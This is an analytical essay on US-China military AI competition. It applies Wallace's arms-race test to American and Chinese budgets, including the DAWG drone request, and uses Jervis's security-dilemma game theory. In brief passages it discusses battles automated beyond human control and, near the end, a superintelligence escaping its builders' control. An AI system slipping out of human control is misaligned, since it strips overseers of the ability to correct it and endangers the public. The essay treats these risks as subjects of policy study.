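# What drives military AI competition between the United States and China: security dilemmas, bureaucratic momentum or perceived technological gaps

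## What counts as an arms race, and whether military AI meets the test

The United States and China have the two largest military budgets in the world, and both are building artificial intelligence into their armed forces. SIPRI (2026), the peace research institute in Stockholm, put American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion and Chinese spending at an estimated $336 billion. The Department of Defense, usually known as the Pentagon, oversees the American forces. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belongs to the Chinese Communist Party.

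Military AI is any AI that armed forces use. It ranges from routine software, such as programs that sort through images or help a commander choose between plans, to drones that select their own targets. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that Russia and Ukraine both already deploy drones able to find and destroy a target without explicit human permission. In the United States, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has ordered AI into a variety of military systems, and the Pentagon's most striking recent funding request was for drones and the software that coordinates them. The office in charge is the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which absorbed Replicator, an earlier programme for buying cheap drones by the thousand. The PLA expects today's networked warfare to give way to "intelligentised warfare", in which AI and autonomous systems are central.

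AI itself is not a weapon, though. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) compares it to electricity, the internal combustion engine and computer networks, which are general-purpose technologies used by many industries as well as by armies. That makes an arms race in AI hard to measure. Before the First World War, a naval attaché could count the other side's battleships, but AI can't be counted that way because it is built into other things, such as a drone's autopilot or a supply database.

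Scholars disagree about why the two countries are competing in military AI. One explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps each state takes to protect itself make the other less secure, so the other arms too. Another is bureaucratic momentum, meaning that programmes continue and grow because organisations, careers and contracts depend on them, whatever the rival does. A third is the perceived technological gap, in which each side reacts to a lead it believes the other has or will soon have, whether or not that lead exists.

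Public debate tends to focus on the phrase "arms race" rather than on the causes of the competition. In 2015 a group of prominent AI researchers signed an open letter warning that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Three years later Michael Griffin, then an under secretary of defense who wanted more money for AI, thought there might be such a race but that "we're not yet in it". By 2020 Will Roper, who bought technology for the US Air Force, was worried about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". Scharre collected these remarks to dispute most of them, which required him to define an arms race.

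### Wallace's definition

He took it from the political scientist Michael D. Wallace, who wrote in a 1979 article, "Arms Races and Escalation", that an arms race involves "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays" of two or more nations. Their foreign and defence policies must also depend heavily on each other, and their capabilities must be "roughly comparable". A state that modernises its forces with a rival in mind is therefore not in an arms race unless both countries' military spending is growing abnormally fast.

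Wallace treated the historical growth rate of military budgets, 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, as normal. In an arms race, budgets grow by more than 10 percent a year, sometimes by 20 or 25. His thresholds don't classify growth between 5 and 10 percent, where much of the current evidence falls.

Wallace also set a condition about causes, which matters more here than his numerical test. The growth has to come from "the competitive pressure of the military itself", not from "domestic forces exogenous to this rivalry". Suppose that both the Pentagon and the PLA grew by 15 percent a year because in each capital a coalition of offices and contractors had programmes to protect. That growth would easily pass the numerical test, but Wallace would still not call it an arms race.

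So saying that the United States and China are in an arms race, in Wallace's sense, already rules out bureaucratic momentum as the main cause. The everyday definition does too, since it describes rival states raising spending or forces abnormally fast *in response to each other*. This is circular if the aim is to find out what drives the competition. A perceived gap also fits the definition awkwardly, because a state frightened by an imaginary lead does feel the pressure of rivalry, but its rival's military may not be growing abnormally fast, in which case the growth is not simultaneous. The solution is to apply only the numerical half of the test and leave the cause open.

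A second weakness of Wallace's test is that it measures only spending. Scharre notes that other scholars use other thresholds, or none, and that many count rapid growth in *forces* as well as in spending. With cheap drones, forces can grow quickly without a similar rise in spending. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that if extra money did not arrive, the department could trade away some of its expensive, "exquisite" weapons for low-cost autonomous ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. A military that did this on a large scale could transform its forces while its total budget barely changed, and Wallace's test would not detect it.

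### Scharre's answer in 2021

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met most of the definition, since they were competing, their policies were interdependent and their capabilities were roughly comparable. But he argued that their spending did not support the claim of an arms race. His best figure was an outside estimate by Bloomberg Government, a news and data service, of about $5 billion for AI-related research and development in the American defence budget for fiscal 2020. That was roughly 0.7 percent of the total, which exceeded $700 billion. Private investment was much larger, but most of it had nothing to do with weapons, so including it would weaken the case for calling the competition an *arms* race.

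Wallace's test measured growth over time, whereas Scharre gave AI's share of the budget in a single year. The share is still informative because it was so small. AI research made up 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget, so doubling it in a year would have increased the whole budget by only an extra 0.7 percent, far too little to turn normal growth into a race. Scharre called estimates of this kind crude, and even a crude one was good enough for 2020, but there have been seven budgets since.

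### The DAWG request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The office had received $225.9 million the year before. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) put the increase at 24,070 percent. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that it appeared to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. The DAWG request was about 3.6 percent of the total defence request of $1.5 trillion, five times the share that Scharre had found too small to matter.

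Those two percentages are not comparable. The 0.7 percent was an estimate of AI research across the whole department, while the 3.6 percent is one office's budget line for drones and autonomy. That line leaves out AI spending elsewhere, including the "artificial intelligence and data infrastructure" that officials listed separately among the president's priorities. It also includes much that is not AI, such as fuel and airframes. The acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, described $53.6 billion of the drone money as paying for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", in a briefing covered by DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*. Contested logistics means keeping troops supplied under attack.

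Starting from $225.9 million also exaggerates the growth rate, because that was the budget of one small, new office and the Pentagon was already spending on autonomy elsewhere. For fiscal 2026 it had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems as a whole. Compared with that, $53.6 billion is a fourfold increase. The two categories may not match exactly, but fourfold is probably closer than 242-fold to what the Pentagon was proposing, and it is still an enormous rise for one year.

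But the Pentagon meant to spread the $53.6 billion over five years, according to Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, who told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress could cut it to $10 billion for now without really changing the plan. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the spending would take up to five years, with heavier buying at the start and an option to compress it into two. Divided evenly over five years, the request is about $11 billion a year, or 0.7 percent of $1.5 trillion. Scharre reported the same share for 2020. The match is a coincidence, since the two figures have little in common, but it shows how much the answer depends on the choice of denominator and time span.

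The DAWG increase is better compared with Wallace's thresholds as a share of the national total. The White House (2026) described its $1.5 trillion request as an increase of $445 billion, or 42 percent, which implies a 2026 total of about $1,055 billion. Adding the whole DAWG increase in one year would raise that total by about 5 percent, enough on its own to bring a budget growing at Wallace's normal rate to the edge of his arms-race rate. Spending on AI research in 2020 was too small to have that effect. Scharre's argument from size would therefore have been seriously weakened if Congress had granted the money and the Pentagon had spent it quickly.

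### What Congress has offered instead

Congress has not granted the DAWG request. Only $1 billion of it was in the base budget, which goes through the ordinary yearly appropriations bills. The other $53.6 billion was in a separate $350 billion package that the administration wanted to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve spending by simple majority. Until 2025 Congress had never used reconciliation for defence appropriations. The procedure works only if the majority party is united, and the Republicans were divided.

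The two Republican senators in charge of defence appropriations, Susan Collins and Mitch McConnell, said in June 2026 that they did not believe the package would happen. House Republicans drew up a smaller one in July, with $60 billion for defence. According to Defense One's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, that money would mostly have gone to costs of the war with Iran, particularly replacing munitions. Mesa (2026) reported in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* on 12 November that the House had adopted the budget resolution for the smaller package by two votes, but the Senate had not voted on it before the midterm elections. That day President Trump was urging senators to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats took control of Congress in January.

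A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). On 23 November, Beinart's *Coons: Congress ‘Out Of Time’ To Do Reconciliation* (2026) reported that Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, thought the same.

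The Senate's ordinary appropriations bill would give DAWG more than the House's, though neither bill is law. The House bill, which Insinna (2026) described in June in *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, sets aside $1 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including an "additional" $3 billion for DAWG. The summary does not make clear whether this comes on top of the $1 billion in the base request, so the Senate figure is either $3 billion or $4 billion.

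The Senate's offer is more than 90 percent below what the Pentagon wanted, but still at least a thirteenfold increase on what DAWG had in 2026. For Wallace's test, the relevant figure is total American defence spending, which an extra $3 billion or $4 billion would raise by less than half a percent. By that measure, Scharre's old point about size still holds.

The Senate committee objected to how the drones were funded, but not to the drones themselves. It moved nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as one-time money, including DAWG's share, into the yearly base budget. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it complained that "one-time infusions of cash" could not produce lasting progress. A few billion dollars in the base budget may be worth more to DAWG than the amount suggests, because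 base funding is easier to repeat the next year.

### Chinese spending

None of this has an equivalent for China. Beijing announces a total for national defence every March. China Daily's *China proposes 7% increase in defense budget for 2026* gives that year's figure as about 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.9 billion), up 7 percent on the year before. The state-run newspaper stressed that growth had stayed in single digits for an eleventh year. The rate had been 7.2 percent in each of the three previous years, according to RTHK's *China's defence budget growth slows to 7pc* (2026).

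Even this total is uncertain. SIPRI's estimate for 2025 is almost $60 billion higher than even the official budget for 2026, so the two evidently count different things. Neither figure separates out AI. Outsiders compiled the American figure of $5 billion from budget documents, which was possible because those documents run to thousands of lines. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military research so that each can use the other's technology, makes spending harder to trace because work that ends up in a PLA system may have started in a civilian budget. Published procurement notices can show some of what the PLA orders, but they do not add up to a total, so any confident figure for Chinese military AI spending is suspect.

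What can be compared is overall growth.

| Budget | Change on the year before | Position against Wallace's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 (SIPRI) | down 7.5% | below normal growth |
| China, 2025 (SIPRI) | up 7.4% | between normal and race |
| China, official budget for 2026 (China Daily) | up 7% | between normal and race |
| United States, full request for fiscal 2027 (White House) | up 42% | far above the race threshold |
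| United States, fiscal 2027 request without reconciliation (from Defense One's figures) | up about 9% | between normal and race |

American military spending fell in 2025 while China's rose, which clearly fails the "simultaneous" part of the test. But that result is slightly misleading, because American spending fell mainly when Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, after $127 billion over the three previous years. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter's account of the SIPRI figures, American investment in forces meant to deter China increased.

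The figures for fiscal 2027 have the opposite problem. A 42 percent rise would have been far above what Wallace considered normal, but it was only a request. Without reconciliation, the increase over everything Congress provided for 2026 is about 9 percent before inflation and somewhat less after it. Coons expected the final total to be closer to $1 trillion, which would be less than in 2026 if he was counting the same items. China's growth is steadier, and every year it is above Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for an arms race.

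China is also not the only reason for the American increase. The Senate committee names Russia, Iran and North Korea as well, and a large part of the money is for munitions, which the war with Iran has depleted. Scharre also expected an arms race to take a growing share of national wealth, but the committee puts its bill at 3.22 percent of American GDP, well below the Cold War average.

By Wallace's numbers, the United States and China are not in an arms race on total military spending, though both have recently exceeded his normal range. The test cannot be completed for military AI alone because the Chinese figures are missing. The American figures show very fast growth from a small base, but most of the increase has been requested and not approved.

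### An arms race or a technology race

Journalists use "arms race" more loosely than Wallace did. Arab News' *China raises defense budget by 7 percent for 2026*, an agency report, describes China's build-up as fuelling an arms race in Asia, based on growth that Wallace would not have classed as one. When politicians talk about a race, they often mean the much broader competition to develop AI and use it across a whole economy.

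Researchers mostly distinguish military AI competition from AI competition as a whole. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She found that scholars tend to agree that the overall competition is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accept that it could include one in military applications. Their rejection of the broader label is notable because they were looking for nuclear parallels, and the arms race is the most famous one.

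Many of them prefer the term "technology race". A 2022 study by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz discusses, models such a race by combining the security dilemma of a nuclear arms race with features of a patent race, where nobody knows how far away the prize is and whoever reaches it first gains most. In the model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and spending on safety can increase the risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

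History gives the broader label some support. Scharre points out that Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's rose by 7 percent. Europe then used its industrial lead to gain military power over most of the world. If AI is at all similar, the side that adopts it faster in factories and hospitals may gain more military power in the long run than the side with the larger drone budget. Comparing weapons spending would then miss the more important competition.

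Arbel and Tokson also reject the broader label. They argue that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that leads do not last because knowledge leaks. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson allow for exceptions such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, where leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a durable advantage, though they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to limit it. Much of their case depends on that forecast.

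The objection that AI competition has no finish line is weaker than it looks, at least for arms races. The Anglo-German naval race had none either, and Wallace's definition does not require one because it concerns the rate at which both sides spend. Two states can ruin themselves through such spending without either winning. Arbel and Tokson do undermine the promise that goes with the word "race", made in the White House's AI Action Plan among other places, that the United States can *win*.

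Scharre borrowed another sense of the term from biology, in which predators and prey evolve against each other, claws against armour, without either gaining ground for long. He thought militaries could fall into an "arms race in speed", each automating more of its decisions to keep up with the other, until battles ran too fast for people to control. Chinese scholars have written about such a point as a battlefield "singularity", and American scholars have written about "hyperwar". Budget figures would not show this kind of race because the militaries would be competing on reaction time.

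Arbel and Tokson also object that using the word "race" affects how people behave. Hegseth has said of military AI that "speed wins". A government that believes this invests faster, and its rival takes the investment as a sign of aggressive intent and speeds up in turn. Each can then point to the other as proof that the race was real from the start.

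## How the security dilemma leads two fearful states to arm

The loop of investment and alarm that Arbel and Tokson describe is much older than AI. The political scientist John Herz named it the security dilemma in 1950. A year later the historian Herbert Butterfield described the psychology behind it: people can't feel the fear they cause in others as they feel their own, so they don't see why the other side should be nervous. Most scholars now work from the version in Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

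The security dilemma arises because no authority above states can enforce a promise between the United States and China or rescue either from the other. Neither can be sure what the other intends, and even a peaceful government can't bind its successor. A careful state therefore buys some protection, but most military equipment, unlike bars on a window, can also threaten others.

In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet strong enough for that could also raid a rival's coast and cut off its trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be for attack. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British were right that Germany intended its navy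 as a weapon against Britain, but that they often forgot their own fleet threatened Germany's colonies and trade.

The rival's reply makes matters worse because the first state tends to read it as aggression. A government that knows it is peaceful tends to assume that others know it too, so it sees no defensive reason for the rival to arm. In 1949 a senator asked Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, whether any country had cause to fear the new NATO treaty unless it was planning an attack. Acheson agreed that none did, and added a biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, Soviet objections to NATO were evidence of aggressive intent. Jervis called the resulting cycle of arming and suspicion the "spiral model".

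Two states can enter the spiral without misreading each other, though misreading makes it worse. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser treats the dilemma as the spiral's "rational foundation", because two states that want only security can reason soundly and still end up in competition or at war.

### A game with two states

In 1903 a British army memorandum considered building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a "considerable defensive advantage". If only Russia built, it would gain a considerable offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memo favoured building and, as Jervis notes in quoting it, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

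The table puts numbers on the same choice for two states that must each decide whether to arm without knowing what the other will do. It shows the value of each outcome to one state, and the other state's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. Arming alone is worse for a state because it pays for weapons it didn't need and frightens the other state. The worst outcome is to hold back while the other arms.

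Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to hold back should therefore arm, since arming is worth 2.6 and holding back is worth 2.4. If the rival makes the same estimate, both arm and get 2 each, though neither wanted anything from the other and both would have preferred the 4 each would get if both held back.

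Jervis calls this kind of game a Stag Hunt, after a story in Rousseau. Hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag, but each will run off after a rabbit if he suspects the others are about to. It is a problem of trust, and anything that raises *p* above the threshold solves it.

If the payoff for arming alone rises from 3 to 5, a state gains more by arming alone than from peace with an equal. Arming is then worth 2 + 3*p*. Restraint is still worth 4*p*, which is less for any probability *p*, so even a state that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by arming. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and more trust doesn't help because the two states' aims conflict. In a single round both states always arm, but they can cooperate if they expect to play repeatedly, since each can punish the other later.

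The payoff of 0 for a state that gets caught out also matters. If it rises to 1, because the state can recover, the threshold in the original game falls from two thirds to one half. Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else. He cited the argument over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would mean near-certain catastrophe. Disagreements today about how fast to adopt military AI are often also about how badly a state would fare if its rival got ahead.

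### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis named two things that affect how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. It can be measured in money. If a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, each reply is smaller than the build-up that prompted it, and the race dies down. Lewis Richardson's equations for arms races also depend on how strongly each side replies. The balance matters in a crisis too, because if the side that strikes first would win, a frightened state has a reason to start a war it doesn't want.

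The other is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Jervis gave the example of submarine-launched nuclear missiles. They were hard to find, and in 1978 they were probably not accurate enough to destroy many military targets, so they suited retaliation much better than a surprise attack. Each side could build as many as it liked without giving the other a military reason to respond. Anti-submarine equipment was threatening, and a state could show peaceful intentions by doing without it. Land-based missiles gave no such reassurance, because a state could use them either to retaliate or to strike first.

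The two variables combine into four situations.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive arms look alike | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy what aggressors buy, and gain by striking first. | The dilemma exists, but both sides can be reasonably secure. |
| Offensive and defensive arms look different | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. |

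Jervis thought that in most of history, defenders had the advantage but states could not tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Europe before 1914 came closest to the more dangerous case, in which the attacker has the advantage and preparations still look alike, but only because its leaders misjudged their weapons. Trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, yet leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, so they armed fast and planned to move first. If governments had understood this, Jervis argued, they would have been in the safest of his four situations. The United States and China could make a similar mistake with AI, since no great powers have yet fought each other with it and both sides are guessing whether it favors the attacker or the defender.

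### When arming pays even though the rival will reply

Making a rival less secure may benefit a state by deterring an attack or improving the regional balance of power. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre draws on Glaser to argue that the danger lies in how the rival responds. A state should therefore compare its position after that response with where it would have been had it not armed. Arming can still leave it better off, for example when the rival can't afford to match it or was going to arm anyway. In the two-state game, arming is also the better choice whenever *p* is below two thirds.

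Glaser's 2004 article *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* centers on the difference between this kind of arming, which he calls rational, and "suboptimal" arming. If a state had no better option, the danger that follows comes from its circumstances rather than from the arms race. If it could have chosen restraint or a treaty, the build-up itself has made it less safe. Glaser thus treats some arms races as sensible policy, a possibility that the usual picture of two states trapped in a spiral tends to hide.

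A build-up can leave a state worse off in several ways. The rival may match it exactly, so the balance stays the same and both have wasted their money. The build-up may also persuade the rival that the state is aggressive. Or the new weapons may make war worse once both sides have them. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Gas added to the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant military advantage.

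Rational fear also can't explain why a government would arm in ways that hurt its own interests. The government may have misjudged its rival, or its military offices and contractors may have got what they wanted. Jervis allowed for the second possibility in 1978, noting that the security dilemma is harder to escape when a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake.

### Software, drones and speed

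Military AI clearly belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive postures can't be distinguished. A program that recognises ships can help a coastal battery defend a beach or help a fleet clear the way for a landing. A drone's range and warhead give some clue to its purpose, but the software that makes it autonomous could go into almost any drone. AI's civilian uses make its purpose even harder to judge, as Kot argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025).

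The quantity of a rival's weapons isn't much help in judging it here either, although Jervis thought an observer could learn something from quantity when the type of weapon wasn't informative. China publishes no figure for military AI, and nobody can count software from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that even direct assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same balance of forces and each conclude that it would win.

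Inspections might help in principle, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side exposes too much about the other's forces. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies this argument to AI. The problem looks especially difficult for weapons software. Proving that a drone can't choose its own targets would probably require showing an inspector the code, and an update the next day could invalidate the proof.

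It is much less certain whether military AI favours attack or defence. Large numbers of cheap drones might favour a defender, for example by sinking an invasion fleet. An AI system that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers would favour the attacker. It would also be far more alarming, because it would threaten the other side's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues report that James Fearon, a political scientist, expects countermeasures to defeat such systems, even very intelligent ones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think smaller wars are likely to speed up the competition by showing what works in battle. They think the effect of this on the risk of war between great powers depends partly on whether the technology helps attack or defence.

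Scharre's "arms race in speed" is the clearest application of the dilemma to AI. As deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its competitors adopted "Terminators" that made faster, though possibly worse, decisions while American machines still only helped people decide. A commander who needs a minute to approve a shot would be at a disadvantage against a system that needs a second. The commander could accept the disadvantage or hand more of the decision to a machine. If the commander automates, the enemy then faces the same problem and automates further.

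Navies already let machines control the close defence of ships because people are too slow to stop an incoming missile. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* relies on a comparison with financial markets for the wider claim that whole battles could move too fast for humans to make the decisions. Traders automated to keep up with each other, and one result was "flash crashes", in which prices collapsed or jumped within moments. Regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can order two armies to stop, so they would have to agree on a halt themselves. The comparison is a good one, but it is only an analogy, and Scharre presents the military version as a possibility.

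Scharre also worries that fear of a rival will make militaries skip tests, but the pressure in his best example was bureaucratic. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. Militaries clearly do cut corners under pressure, but that pressure doesn't have to come from a rival. If an AI weapon fails because nobody tested it properly, that won't by itself show that the security dilemma was to blame.

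### Taiwan and regional primacy

The main objection to this account is that Washington and Beijing understand each other quite well. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and prepares for the possibility of defending it. Beyond Taiwan, both want to be the leading power in East Asia, and only one of them can be. Chinese leaders who worry about American drones are right to see a threat, because those drones could stop them from doing something they want to be able to do. In the two-state game, the payoff for a lead that could decide Taiwan's fate may well be 5 rather than 3, which is more than the payoff for an equal peace.

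The right policy toward a rival depends on whether it is arming out of fear. In *Fear factor* (2024), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Glaser separates "greedy" states, which want more than security, from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state, which for the United States would mean strengthening its military advantages over China and making its resolve plain. Against an insecure state, the same measures can make things worse. Mistaking a greedy state for an insecure one is just as harmful. Jervis thought Britain applied the lesson of the spiral too readily in the 1930s, when it took Hitler for an insecure leader with limited grievances and tried to conciliate him.

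Taiwan doesn't fit neatly under either label, because Beijing and Washington can each believe they are the defender. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory and sees itself as preventing its loss, while Washington regards the island's present separation from the mainland as the status quo.

A defensive commitment can also require offensive forces. Jervis describes France after the First World War, which had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe and could only do so by attacking Germany. If France was strong enough to keep that promise, it was a danger to Germany whatever it intended. The United States is in a similar position, since forces able to operate across the Pacific and defeat an invasion of Taiwan could also do China a lot of other harm. Much the same problem arose in the region after the United States conquered the Philippines, when neither it nor Japan could secure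 its own territories without weakening the other's defences.

The conflict over Taiwan is real, and it exists alongside the security dilemma. It gives both sides a reason to arm even if they trust each other, and the dilemma adds fear about what else the weapons might be for. The mix probably varies by system. A drone fleet for the Taiwan Strait is mostly about Taiwan. Automating more of a nuclear force's warning and command systems would do little to settle who governs the island, and if both sides did it, both would be in more danger. That choice looks more like the original game with the 3.

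### Offensive and defensive realists

Offensive realists think it hardly matters whether states are greedy. John Mearsheimer, the best known of them, has long argued that a great power is safest when it dominates its own region and keeps any rival from dominating another. On that view, China wants primacy in Asia for security and the United States opposes it for the same reason, so their aims conflict because both are afraid. *War and International Politics* (2025) describes security competition among China, Russia and the United States as "back with a vengeance", and Mearsheimer's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) calls such competition endemic to the modern state system. The magazine India's World quotes the later article's core argument: "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

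In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Sebastian Rosato (2026) makes a related argument against Jervis, that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. He reviewed the record from 1871 to 1990 and concluded that this structural view explains it better than the offence-defence balance does.

Defensive realists such as Glaser accept that no authority stands above states but deny that competition always follows. Their favourite example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union essentially gave up defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Even a shield meant for defence can threaten a rival, because a country that could block retaliation could strike first without fear. Each side's shield would therefore have pushed the other to build more missiles. In an essay for Foreign Affairs, Glaser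 uses the treaty to show that cooperation, and sometimes restraint by one side alone, can be a state's best way to protect itself.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is decent but inconclusive evidence for Glaser's view. The Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than a decade after it was signed, as Rosato would expect, and the United States withdrew in 2002. Glaser's supporters can answer that the competition would have been worse with missile shields.

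The two camps disagree somewhat less than they seem to, because Rosato allows that competition can vary in intensity. For a government deciding whether to automate its weapons this year or in ten years, intensity is most of what matters. States also had no government above them throughout the period, so that can't explain what changed between 2020, when American military AI spending was small, and 2026, when the Pentagon made its request for DAWG. The timing must have another cause, such as new technology, a new estimate of the rival or a new budget opportunity.

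### How Chinese scholars describe the rivalry

Most of the English-language debate is based on American fears. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines Chinese views through 140 Chinese articles on military AI, published between 1988 and 2022 and written mainly by military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The United States appears in 90 of the articles and is named more often than all other countries combined.

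Interest was slight until 2015 and then rose quickly. In late 2014 the Pentagon had announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which aimed to use new technology to keep the American military ahead of Russia and China as their forces improved. Many Chinese strategists saw this as an attempt to use AI to widen the gap. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at Go. AlphaGo had no military purpose, but an analysis of what it might mean for command decisions became the most cited article in the collection. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote that article, wrote elsewhere that a country which fell behind in this kind of warfare might never catch up, because it might not have time to do so during a war. In 2017 the Chinese government published a national AI plan that included military command and defence equipment.

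These events look like a spiral. China's forces improved, the United States responded with the Third Offset, Chinese strategists saw that response as a threat, and Beijing published its plan. According to the same study, American fears of losing the AI race then helped bring about export controls on advanced chips. Robert Work, who asked how America should respond to rivals with Terminators, was also one of the Third Offset's main promoters. The strategy gave Chinese officers a reason to automate, though they were hardly misreading it, since the Pentagon did intend to stay ahead of them.

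However, the articles are not pure evidence for the security dilemma, because their main concern is a technological gap. They mostly discuss catching up with the United States, with considerable admiration for it, and seldom discuss overtaking it. Some of the writers also have a professional interest in raising alarm. Wang Li, who wrote in 2017 that China "urgently needs to catch up", worked for China Electronics Technology Group, a large state-owned defence company. Dissent is rare, but Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that adopting AI on the strength of vague hopes could bring the PLA "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". The articles are all public and don't state official policy. The collection also ends before the recent surge in both countries' AI industries, so Chinese views may well have changed.

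### Superintelligence as a problem of trust

Some recent papers apply the dilemma to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, which neither army has. Supporters of an American race to build it believe that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, racing is very dangerous. A rival that saw itself losing might attack the data centres before the project was finished, the winner might lose control of the system, and whoever did control it could overpower the institutions of their own country. They conclude that both governments should prefer that nobody build it, which makes the race a Stag Hunt, or in their words a "trust dilemma".

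They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back while the other races. By the calculation used earlier, each government should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance (about 11 percent) that the other will. Even quite poor verification could therefore be good enough, and they expect it to be fairly good because a project of this kind would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the long run, when better algorithms may let a state build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

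That low threshold depends on the payoffs, though, and another example by Katzke and Futerman produces a high one. Suppose Washington thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. Suppose it also considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cared only about its own survival would build, because a 10 percent risk is better than 20 percent. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure of Chinese restraint. The threshold can therefore be anywhere from about 11 percent to 90 percent, depending mainly on how dangerous the race itself is. People who are confident of winning and of controlling the result may even prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, in which case trusting China to hold back would not persuade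 them to do the same.

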